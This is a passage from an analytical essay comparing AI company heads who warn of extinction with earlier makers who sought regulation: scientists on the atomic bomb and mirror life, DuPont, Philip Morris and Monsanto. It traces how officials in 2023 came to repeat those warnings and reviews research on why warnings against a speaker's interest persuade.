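Officials moved quickly this time. The scientists briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments and the UN. UNESCO recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks. A new White House policy then barred federal funding for mirror-life research along with other work on dangerous pathogens, as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports. Laboratories that break the policy can lose their federal funding and go five years without new grants. No government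 has yet passed a law against the research.

Some experts think all this is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, considers a mirror organism far beyond present science. Zhu wants to build mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because they could produce useful drugs. Adamala would stop at that point, because a mirror cell would be fairly easy to make from there. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts mirror life ten to thirty years away.

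The distance may be one reason the warning met so little resistance. Adamala and Glass gave up a line of research, but no company had staff or customers who depended on it. Glass doesn't expect that to last. He said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that a future drug company might promise to build mirror life safely and ask the public to trust it.

### DuPont changes sides

DuPont had questioned the case against CFCs for a decade when, in June 1986, two of its scientists ran its production forecasts through atmospheric models. Worldwide use was growing by several percent a year, and in the models this growth significantly depleted the ozone layer under almost every assumption. The scientists recommended capping production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September the company announced its support for international limits.

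Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont also expected to make money. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans had left manufacturers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices hadn't risen for more than ten years. The substitutes were hard to make, so few companies would produce them, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Customers wouldn't pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. The higher price wouldn't provoke much opposition, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

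DuPont preferred to phase out CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted it done in ten. The company backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which called for halving CFC production by the end of the century, partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law that would not apply to its European competitors.

In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the managers had settled that question two years earlier, when they turned towards substitutes. DuPont's head of external affairs had also urged colleagues to announce first so that the company would get most of the credit.

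DuPont's explanation that it followed the science has some merit, since both decisions came soon after new evidence. Profit alone can't explain the timing, because DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s and then cut its research on them when the threat of regulation faded. European producers had the same long-term interest in more expensive chemicals, yet they accepted only limits that let output keep growing. Maxwell and Briscoe accept much of this, counting the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation among the causes. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to the chronology in Smith (1998), *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, which rules out the cruder theory that the company wanted a ban because those patents were running out.

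The profits were also less secure than DuPont had hoped. The company had helped to start the regulation but could not control how it developed. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from restricted supply and scheduled an eventual phaseout of the most widely used substitute. Electronics manufacturers switched to washing circuit boards with water, or stopped washing them, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

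The treaty still worked. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States moved its own deadline to 1995 after DuPont executives had urged the EPA to go faster. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The CFC case shows that a rule can be good even if people distrust the motives of a company that supports it. But DuPont, unlike most companies, could earn more by selling less of the chemical that did the damage.

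### Philip Morris and federal regulation

Philip Morris asked for regulation while intending to go on selling cigarettes. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco, and Philip Morris and four other companies sued to stop it. In early 2000, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Philip Morris vice president Steve Parrish said there might one day be an appropriate way to regulate tobacco. According to California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO I*, he added that the company would not drop its suit. The companies won in March, and Philip Morris then began to lobby Congress to give the FDA the authority the court had just ruled it lacked.

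McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, traced the company's turn toward supporting regulation through about 3,000 internal documents. The company ran twelve focus groups to find out which explanation people would believe, and participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. Parrish told the board that regulation would help Philip Morris pass for a normal, legitimate corporation. In a company poll, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. Managers also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from a Republican Congress than a Democratic one.

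Philip Morris wanted text-only warnings that covered a quarter of the pack. It wanted a law under which the FDA could not eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste bad, and companies could keep calling brands "light". It also wanted federal law to continue blocking certain lawsuits under state law. When a senator's staff drafted a bill without that last protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill it. The company hid its support for the two bills it liked best, and was glad that other tobacco companies opposed them, because this made the bills look less like favours to the industry.

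Supporting FDA regulation also made commercial sense for Philip Morris. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes* describes cheap new brands, such as Bronco and Roger, that were taking customers from Marlboro. Advertising restrictions make it harder for new brands to become known. In 2003, the company's chief executive told a House subcommittee that FDA oversight could help Philip Morris market two new products that might be less harmful (Sun Journal, 2003).

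In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), Ruth Malone urged caution about any bill that Philip Morris, the world's largest tobacco company, found palatable. The law that Congress passed in 2009, with the company's support, was tougher than the company's original list. It banned "light" and similar labels and required picture warnings over half of the front and back of each pack. Health groups and their allies in Congress had spent years bargaining over the text, and Philip Morris accepted much that it had once rejected. But the law also bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero, and it let cigarettes on the market by early 2007 stay there while later ones needed permission, which suited Marlboro. Cigarette companies challenged the picture warnings in court, an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012, and further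 lawsuits delayed the next, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts.

### Monsanto before it had a product

In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House to ask for regulation of genetically modified food. "We told him that we have to be regulated," one of them, Leonard Guarraia, recalled to Eichenwald and colleagues. The Reagan administration was deregulating other industries, and Monsanto had no genetically modified food to sell. But the executives feared that a nervous public would reject such food unless the government had approved it.

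By then Monsanto already had much of what it wanted. In June the administration had divided authority over biotechnology among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture, so the visit can't have produced that arrangement. Monsanto's lobbying before the visit mattered more. An earlier head of the EPA had doubted that his agency should oversee field tests, and changed his mind only when Monsanto's people raised the prospect of congressional hearings.

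Former executives said they were confident that food from engineered crops was safe overall, although they recognised concerns about allergens, unknown toxins and environmental effects. They wanted officials to reassure consumers, and did not suggest that the crops could be disastrous.

Monsanto's enthusiasm for rules lasted about six years. New managers took over its biotechnology business in the early 1990s, decided that science had resolved the worries, and wanted to reach the market faster. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy that let companies sell most engineered foods without FDA approval, special tests or labels. Several FDA scientists objected. Henry Miller, who had handled biotechnology at the agency, said the government had done exactly what big agribusiness asked. The policy didn't do the industry much good. The activist Jeremy Rifkin called it a turning point,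 and said mandatory tests and labels would have made it harder to rally the opposition that spread through Europe.

### Scientists who are also sellers

| | When the makers spoke | State of the product | First main official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | June 1945, in secret | Untested | UN commission, January 1946 |
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Early experiments | NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
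| Mirror life | December 2024 | Does not exist | US funding ban, 2026 |
| CFCs | September 1986 | On sale for half a century | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
| Cigarettes | Early 2000 | Long established | Federal law, June 2009 |
| Engineered food | By 1986 | Not yet on sale | Roles for three US agencies, June 1986 |

The scientists spoke early, when stopping or slowing down would have disrupted little besides their own research. Officials responded quickly, mostly with measures that were easy to adopt, such as a commission or a condition on grants. DuPont and Philip Morris spoke decades after their products had spread around the world. Monsanto spoke early, but all three companies asked for rules when they expected the rules to help them sell something. They also got firmer results than most of the scientists. The largest manufacturer backed the only treaty in the table that bound governments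 to reduce a danger.

The heads of AI companies belong partly in each group. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Amodei were researchers before they ran companies, while Altman was a startup investor. Like the scientists, they warned of a catastrophe that had not happened. Anthropic also says it builds frontier AI because others will build it anyway and may take less care, which resembles the reason given in the Franck Report. But Franck's committee had no say over whether to use the bomb, and a company head can delay a product. Berg postponed the experiment that had frightened Pollack, and Adamala abandoned mirror cells, but the AI companies went on building and selling the systems they warned about.

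As sellers, the AI companies most resemble Monsanto in 1986, which also had a young technology, faced an uneasy public and asked for federal oversight. But Monsanto called its product safe. None of these earlier companies asked for rules while publicly saying that its product might kill everyone, as AI companies did in 2023.

DuPont's example is less encouraging for the AI companies than it first appears, because they want oversight of a product that will stay on sale. That makes them more like Philip Morris, although audits might make AI safer in a way that nobody has managed with cigarettes. Outsiders could still improve the tobacco bill, and they worked at it for most of a decade. Monsanto's managers turned against regulation once they had food ready to sell, which is a reason to watch what AI companies do when oversight starts to delay a launch.

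## How AI extinction warnings went from ridicule to official texts by 2023

Before 2023, people who warned that AI might wipe out humanity usually got jokes or polite silence in response. By November 2023, the UN Secretary-General, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had all repeated such a warning in speeches, and 28 countries had agreed in writing that AI could do catastrophic harm. The heads of the AI companies gave their warnings during this change, and officials quoted them. It is hard to tell whether officials would have changed their minds without these warnings, because the release of ChatGPT, the resignation of a famous scientist and much organised campaigning all fell within the same six months.

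### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known joke came from Andrew Ng, who had co-founded one of Google's AI laboratories and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Fusion first ran in February 2015, Ng said he didn't try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that Mars might become overcrowded some day, and machines might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody could yet do anything productive about either. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng made the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, where he said other people were welcome to start committees on killer robots but he didn't want to be on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he also applied the comparison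 to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

Ng built AI for a living, so he was playing down the danger of his own technology. But he openly explained why he thought the danger was remote, and many of his colleagues agreed.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced the winners of its annual Luddite Award, a joke prize named after the English workers who smashed machines two centuries ago. ITIF (2016) gave it to a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned during 2015 that AI could doom humanity. They had won a month-long public vote with 27 percent, according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and complained of "feverish hand-wringing", though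 he added that neither man was personally a Luddite and that both were pioneers. ITIF worried that panic would discourage investment in AI, but investors turned out to be less nervous than it feared.

Officials were more polite than Ng but mostly reached the same conclusion. In October 2016 a White House committee advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because industry experts thought such systems were at least decades away. Britain was a partial exception. In one sentence of its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a very capable system whose goals conflict with people's. This statement came more than a year before ChatGPT's release, but it seems to have had little effect.

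### Makers who warned too early

Earlier warnings had drawn nothing like the official response of 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the danger that worried him most this century. Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and that some national or international oversight might be wise. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he called on governments to regulate it.

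One could discount some of these cases. Altman was running Y Combinator, a startup investor, and OpenAI did not exist until December 2015. Musk had invested in AI companies by 2014 but didn't run one. Legg was speaking to an online forum whose members already worried about AI.

Musk's warning in July 2017 was harder to discount, because he was rich, famous and in the business, and he asked officials face to face to act. He co-chaired OpenAI and ran Tesla, which sold driver-assistance software. He told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and that they should regulate it before a disaster, because afterwards would be too late. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, replied that he was surprised to hear someone suggest regulations before anybody knew what they were dealing with, and the governors did nothing about the warning.

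Makers' warnings had less political effect in 2017 than in 2023, which suggests that a maker's word is not enough by itself. One difference is that OpenAI had nothing on sale in 2017, so the governors had never used a machine that seemed intelligent.

### A letter, and laughter at the White House

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research that underlies modern AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and called in *Time* magazine for an "indefinite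 and worldwide" moratorium.

On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both at a White House briefing, beginning with the letter (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Nobody laughed at the question, and Jean-Pierre answered by mentioning the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She also said that a comprehensive process was under way.

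Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified as Yudkowsky, as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The stenographer marked laughter in the room four times during the next few exchanges, and a laugh from Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She told him again about the comprehensive process, thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter asked about an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, and apologised for bringing up "a little more serious topic".

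Some of the laughter was at Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre teased him about, so it doesn't prove that the people in the room thought the idea absurd. But the scene, four months after ChatGPT's release, resembled the reaction that astronomers had named the "giggle factor".

The pause letter got a better reception in Brussels. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law answered it with a letter calling for a world summit on AI, though they disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarmist passages.

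### May 2023

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, partly so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Hinton, 75, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden stopped by. No evidence connects the meeting to Hinton, and three days is very little time to get four chief executives into one room. The White House was interested in the product, and Jean-Pierre told reporters that Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works", as PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* reported.

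Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a software clone of his voice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, also records the harms Blumenthal said AI was already causing, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. His biggest nightmare was that millions of people would lose their jobs. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said the senators could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

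Altman asked Congress for a new agency to license the most capable systems, for tests of dangerous models before release and for independent audits. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) described this as practically begging, and suggested it might be the first time that the leaders of a new technological revolution had done it. Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses that he couldn't recall when people from large corporations had come before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill*. Both overlooked Monsanto and Philip Morris, which had also sought regulation. Durbin was already a senator when Philip Morris began lobbying Congress for it.

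Extinction hardly came up at the hearing. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology testifying beside him, told the senators that he doubted employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't told them what was. Altman then said that the industry might do significant harm to the world and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," as quoted in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023).

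Altman was vaguer before the Senate than he had been on his blog eight years earlier, and a senator who read aloud a warning about the end of humanity thought it was about unemployment. The hearing strongly suggests that senators wanted to regulate AI and paid attention when a maker asked for regulation, but it gives little reason to think they had extinction in mind.

The British government went further eight days later. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and in a joint statement afterwards, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". A British white paper eight weeks earlier had mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of something unlikely but severe. The company heads must have accepted the new wording,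 because the statement was joint, but it is unclear who suggested it.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after the Downing Street meeting. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It contains no probability, date, remedy or explanation of how AI would kill everyone, so people who wanted to ban advanced AI and people who wanted a few more research grants could both sign it.

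The new one-sentence statement did not commit its signatories to any action, which helps to explain why the company heads signed it and not the pause letter. Signing the letter would have committed OpenAI to stop work for six months. Altman had also complained in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

The Center promoted the signatories mainly as scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has "Top AI Scientists" in its headline, and its opening sentence names Hinton and Bengio before Altman and Hassabis. It later lists the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, executives from Microsoft and Google, AI professors from Chinese universities, and a former president of Estonia. The Center also pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Its full list of signatories includes Bill Gates, the climate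 campaigner Bill McKibben and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. In the release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and said that people hadn't thought about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

The press release's headline also makes a stronger claim than the sentence beneath it. It put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority alongside preventing nuclear war, not that the two dangers were equally large.

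The next day, 31 May, a reporter described the signatories as experts and asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took their warning seriously. Kirby said that the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office, and cited its recent meeting with the heads of technology companies. "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," he finished, and the White House transcript records no laughter at this point.

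The tone changed strikingly in the two months between the exchanges, but other differences make the comparison weak. Doocy asked his question partly for laughs, while the reporter on 31 May asked neutrally. Kirby also had a narrower job than Jean-Pierre, speaking on national security rather than on every subject. And "Everyone on Earth will die" is easier to laugh at when read aloud in a press room than a sentence about global priorities. Even so, Kirby could not easily have laughed at a warning from people whom the vice president had hosted four weeks before, and he brought up that meeting himself.

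### The UN, Brussels and Bletchley

On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened a press conference about disinformation on social media with AI. He said that alarm bells were deafening and "loudest from the developers who designed it". According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he added that these scientists and experts considered AI as grave a threat to humanity's survival as nuclear war. The signatories had not quite said that, but the headline of the Center's press release came close. Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war*, connected his remarks to the extinction statement. A reporter at the press conference also made the connection, asking about the letter from 350 top scientists, "including its makers".

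Besides the letter, Guterres could draw on a recent meeting that the head of OpenAI had joined with his senior managers. He found it interesting that the people in the front line of developing AI were "the first to say that regulation is needed", but added that it wasn't clear exactly what some of them meant. He also liked the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders had proposed one three weeks earlier, though Guterres said several groups had discussed it and only member states could create it. In his opening remarks and again in answer to a question, he insisted that future catastrophe must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing.

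This is the best-documented link in the sequence. A senior official who had met one of the makers repeated their warning, attributed it to them, and drew a conclusion from the fact that it came from them.

Guterres invoked these warnings again on 18 July, telling the Security Council that the creators of generative AI "themselves have warned" of catastrophic and existential risks, as The Business Standard's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence* reported. UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023) called the meeting the Council's first on the threats that AI might pose to peace. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, had convened it, but the Council adopted no resolution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also addressed the Council, as did Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist who had signed the extinction statement.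 Much of what Guterres discussed was more immediate, including fake video, malfunctioning systems and the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. He also said that AI could help to end poverty or cure cancer, according to AFP's *UN chief warns of AI risks to global peace* (2023).

At the G20 summit on 10 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was "telling" that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted political leaders to regulate, according to the European Commission's *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023). Her use of "even" implies that a call for regulation means more coming from AI's makers than it would from, say, consumer groups. Three days later, in her annual speech on the EU's priorities, she read the full extinction statement to the European Parliament and attributed it to hundreds of leading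 AI developers, academics and experts, according to the European Commission's *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023).

The Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the warnings didn't put AI regulation on the EU's agenda. They gave von der Leyen a new reason for the regulation she already wanted, and a reason to ask for international rules as well.

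Sunak quoted the sentence in a speech on 26 October, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He told people not to lose sleep over it and said the government would not rush to regulate. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration does not use the word "extinction". It also cites no scientist or company as its authority, which isn't unusual for a text that 28 governments had to approve.

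### What else could have changed officials' minds

Officials proved some of these connections by quoting the extinction statement or describing their meetings with company heads. Most of the others are inferred only from dates. Hinton left after the pause letter was published, but he hadn't signed it, and he attributed his change of mind to the technology's progress. Sunak met the three company heads a week after Altman's testimony, but not necessarily because of it. The evidence linking the summit to the extinction statement falls between these two kinds. Sunak responded to the statement by saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and he announced the summit on 7 June, but he had already raised AI with other leaders at the G7 in May.

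ChatGPT probably did more than any warning to put AI as a whole on the agenda. Hawley made the same point at the hearing. When Guterres set up a UN advisory body on AI that October, he talked about a year of chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. In the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he describes watching a video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he doesn't speak. ChatGPT is also the best explanation for why politicians listened to Altman in 2023 when Musk had got nowhere in 2017.

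ChatGPT's fame doesn't explain why officials began to talk about extinction. People who had tried a chatbot tended to worry about the things on Blumenthal's list, such as fraud, fake news and jobs. A program that writes school essays doesn't look like a threat to the species, so somebody had to tell officials that its successors might be one. Yudkowsky and the pause letter's signatories did so in March, when ChatGPT was already famous, and the response was laughter and a reference to the AI Bill of Rights. The most obvious explanation for the change between March and June is that company heads joined in the warnings, though officials also had ten more weeks to get used to the idea.

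ChatGPT and the company heads were hardly separate influences. Senators and prime ministers wanted to meet Altman because his company had made ChatGPT.

Hinton and Bengio are harder to rule out. They had no company to promote, they had higher scientific standing than any company head except perhaps Hassabis, and Hinton joined in during those same ten weeks. The Center for AI Safety put their names first, presumably because it expected them to persuade people. The officials' words don't settle the matter. Guterres spoke of "developers" and "creators", and von der Leyen of "makers and inventors", but Hinton had helped to invent the methods behind ChatGPT and could fit any of those descriptions. Sunak just said "experts". Bengio's signature on the pause letter had not been enough to stop the laughter in March, but Hinton's support and resignation might have made the difference.

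Some evidence suggests that the company heads had an influence of their own. Guterres and von der Leyen both remarked that the people building AI were asking for regulation, and a retired professor can't make that request on behalf of an industry.

Organised advocates did much of the unseen work, writing both the pause letter and the extinction statement and collecting the signatures. Open Philanthropy, which had funded early research on mirror life, gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022. The Future of Life Institute also got a three-page memorandum into the record of the Senate hearing, but many others got documents in too. A report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with rights and democratic values, takes up more than 1,200 pages of the record. Advocates had campaigned for over a decade without much success, so their efforts alone can't explain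 the change in 2023. But the company heads had had years to write a joint warning and hadn't. They signed one that advocates had drafted, and without it Guterres and von der Leyen would have had no single sentence to repeat.

The British government had its own reasons for taking part. Britain had left the EU, which was about to pass the first comprehensive AI law, and the government wanted influence in a field where most of the large companies were American. In the joint statement of 24 May it described itself as "well placed to lead the international discussion", and it then convened the Security Council meeting and hosted the summit. Neither would probably have happened in 2023 without a Conservative prime minister who wanted an international role. This ambition explains the venues and much of the timing, but not what Guterres said in June or von der Leyen in September. It also doesn't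 explain the summit's topic, since Sunak could have chosen AI and jobs, or AI and medicine. He chose safety after three company heads had talked to him about existential threats. The British government had written two years earlier that it took such threats seriously.

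## Why people believe a warning that goes against the speaker's interest

António Guterres and Ursula von der Leyen both thought it significant that the people calling AI dangerous were the people building it. Companies normally say their products are safe, so when a chief executive says otherwise, many listeners likewise suppose the evidence must be strong. Psychologists were testing this habit by the 1960s, and economists later worked out that whether it makes sense depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning about a harmless product.

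### Unlikely messengers

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview whose subject argued that the courts should have either more power or less. Some read that the speaker was a prosecutor, and others that he was Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a career criminal. Napolitano persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should be weaker, but when he argued for stronger courts he was about as persuasive as a respected official. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly attributes this to trust, since people seem more honest when they have nothing to gain.

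So people can distrust AI companies and still believe their warnings. But readers of the interview had no doubt about what Napolitano's interest was. A cynical reader might have wondered whether he wanted the courts to lock up his competitors. David Sacks says something similar about the AI companies.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how people's suspicions about a speaker affect whether he changes their opinions. Participants read a speech in which a political candidate sided with environmentalists against a company polluting a river. Some were told that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters, while others were told that he was an environmentalist or was speaking to environmentalists. The speech changed more minds when readers had expected him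 to say the opposite.

Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. One is knowledge bias, the suspicion that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts. The other is reporting bias, the suspicion that he knows the facts but is telling the audience what suits him. A psychology textbook from Lumen Learning gives the examples of expert witnesses paid by the lawyers in a case and celebrities paid to endorse products, both of whom people tend to discount.

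Most arguments about the AI companies concern reporting bias, or whether their heads believe what they say. Knowledge bias gets less attention and may matter more. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei discussed superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page debate. Alexander cites it to show that Amodei was worried before he had a company. It also shows that Amodei already knew people who shared the worry a decade before he signed the extinction statement. Anyone aware of this would have found his signature less surprising, and so less impressive.

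Politics is a closer parallel than crime. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which people read misleading claims about climate change and then a correction from a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest, worked better than those from Democrats or scientists. Readers of every political affiliation responded to them, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

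Benegal and Scruggs (2018) suggested in a political science blog post that statements against the speaker's interest persuade because they are rare and can harm the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost a primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change. A politician who breaks with the party may also attract more attention.

The effect may be weaker than this experiment suggests. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that adding a political endorsement or mentioning a scientific consensus did little to correct misperceptions. AI also has no party line, so an AI executive can surprise people by speaking against a company's interest but probably not by speaking against a party's. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American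 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

### Executives, scientists and officials

Very little published research compares AI executives with other messengers. In the closest experiment, a Chinese study described in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) showed 635 adults a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post appeared to come from an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI, and participants rated its credibility. The data description gives the design but no results. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of speaking against interest, because every post described a risk and there were none in which an AI company called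 AI safe.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. University researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted. Only the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted academics. However, a 2025 study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general.

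These polls don't show that executives' warnings fail, since Napolitano would have done badly in a poll too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives a better reason for doubt. It calls the extinction statement the most successful of the public warnings at getting attention, but finds little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures made the public more interested in regulating AI. If the company heads persuaded anyone in 2023, it was more likely officials, who knew what companies usually ask for, as Senator Durbin's surprise showed. But nobody has run the experiment on officials.

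### When talk is informative

Economists approach the same question by assuming that everyone acts strategically. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard account of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their main example can be put in terms of a technology whose danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An adviser knows the number and reports to an official who doesn't. The official wants a response that matches the danger, while the adviser wants one that is 0.1 higher.

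If the official took the adviser's figure at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to it. The official would expect this and subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the adviser can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official's best response is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, the adviser does better by saying "below", and if it is higher, by saying "above", so the adviser never has a reason to lie.

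The official learns less as the gap between what the speaker and the official want grows, and learns nothing once the gap reaches 0.25. Cheap talk can therefore be informative only if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, and even then it has to be vague. The extinction statement was vague, but officials might not have learned any more from a company head who gave a more exact figure.

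A costly signal can convey more than a free one. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence imagined employers who can't tell able workers, who produce 2, from less able ones, who produce 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for an able worker, who spends 0.75 on it, but not for a less able one, who would have to spend 1.5. Only able workers get the education, so employers can rely on the diploma even if the lessons don't make anyone more productive.

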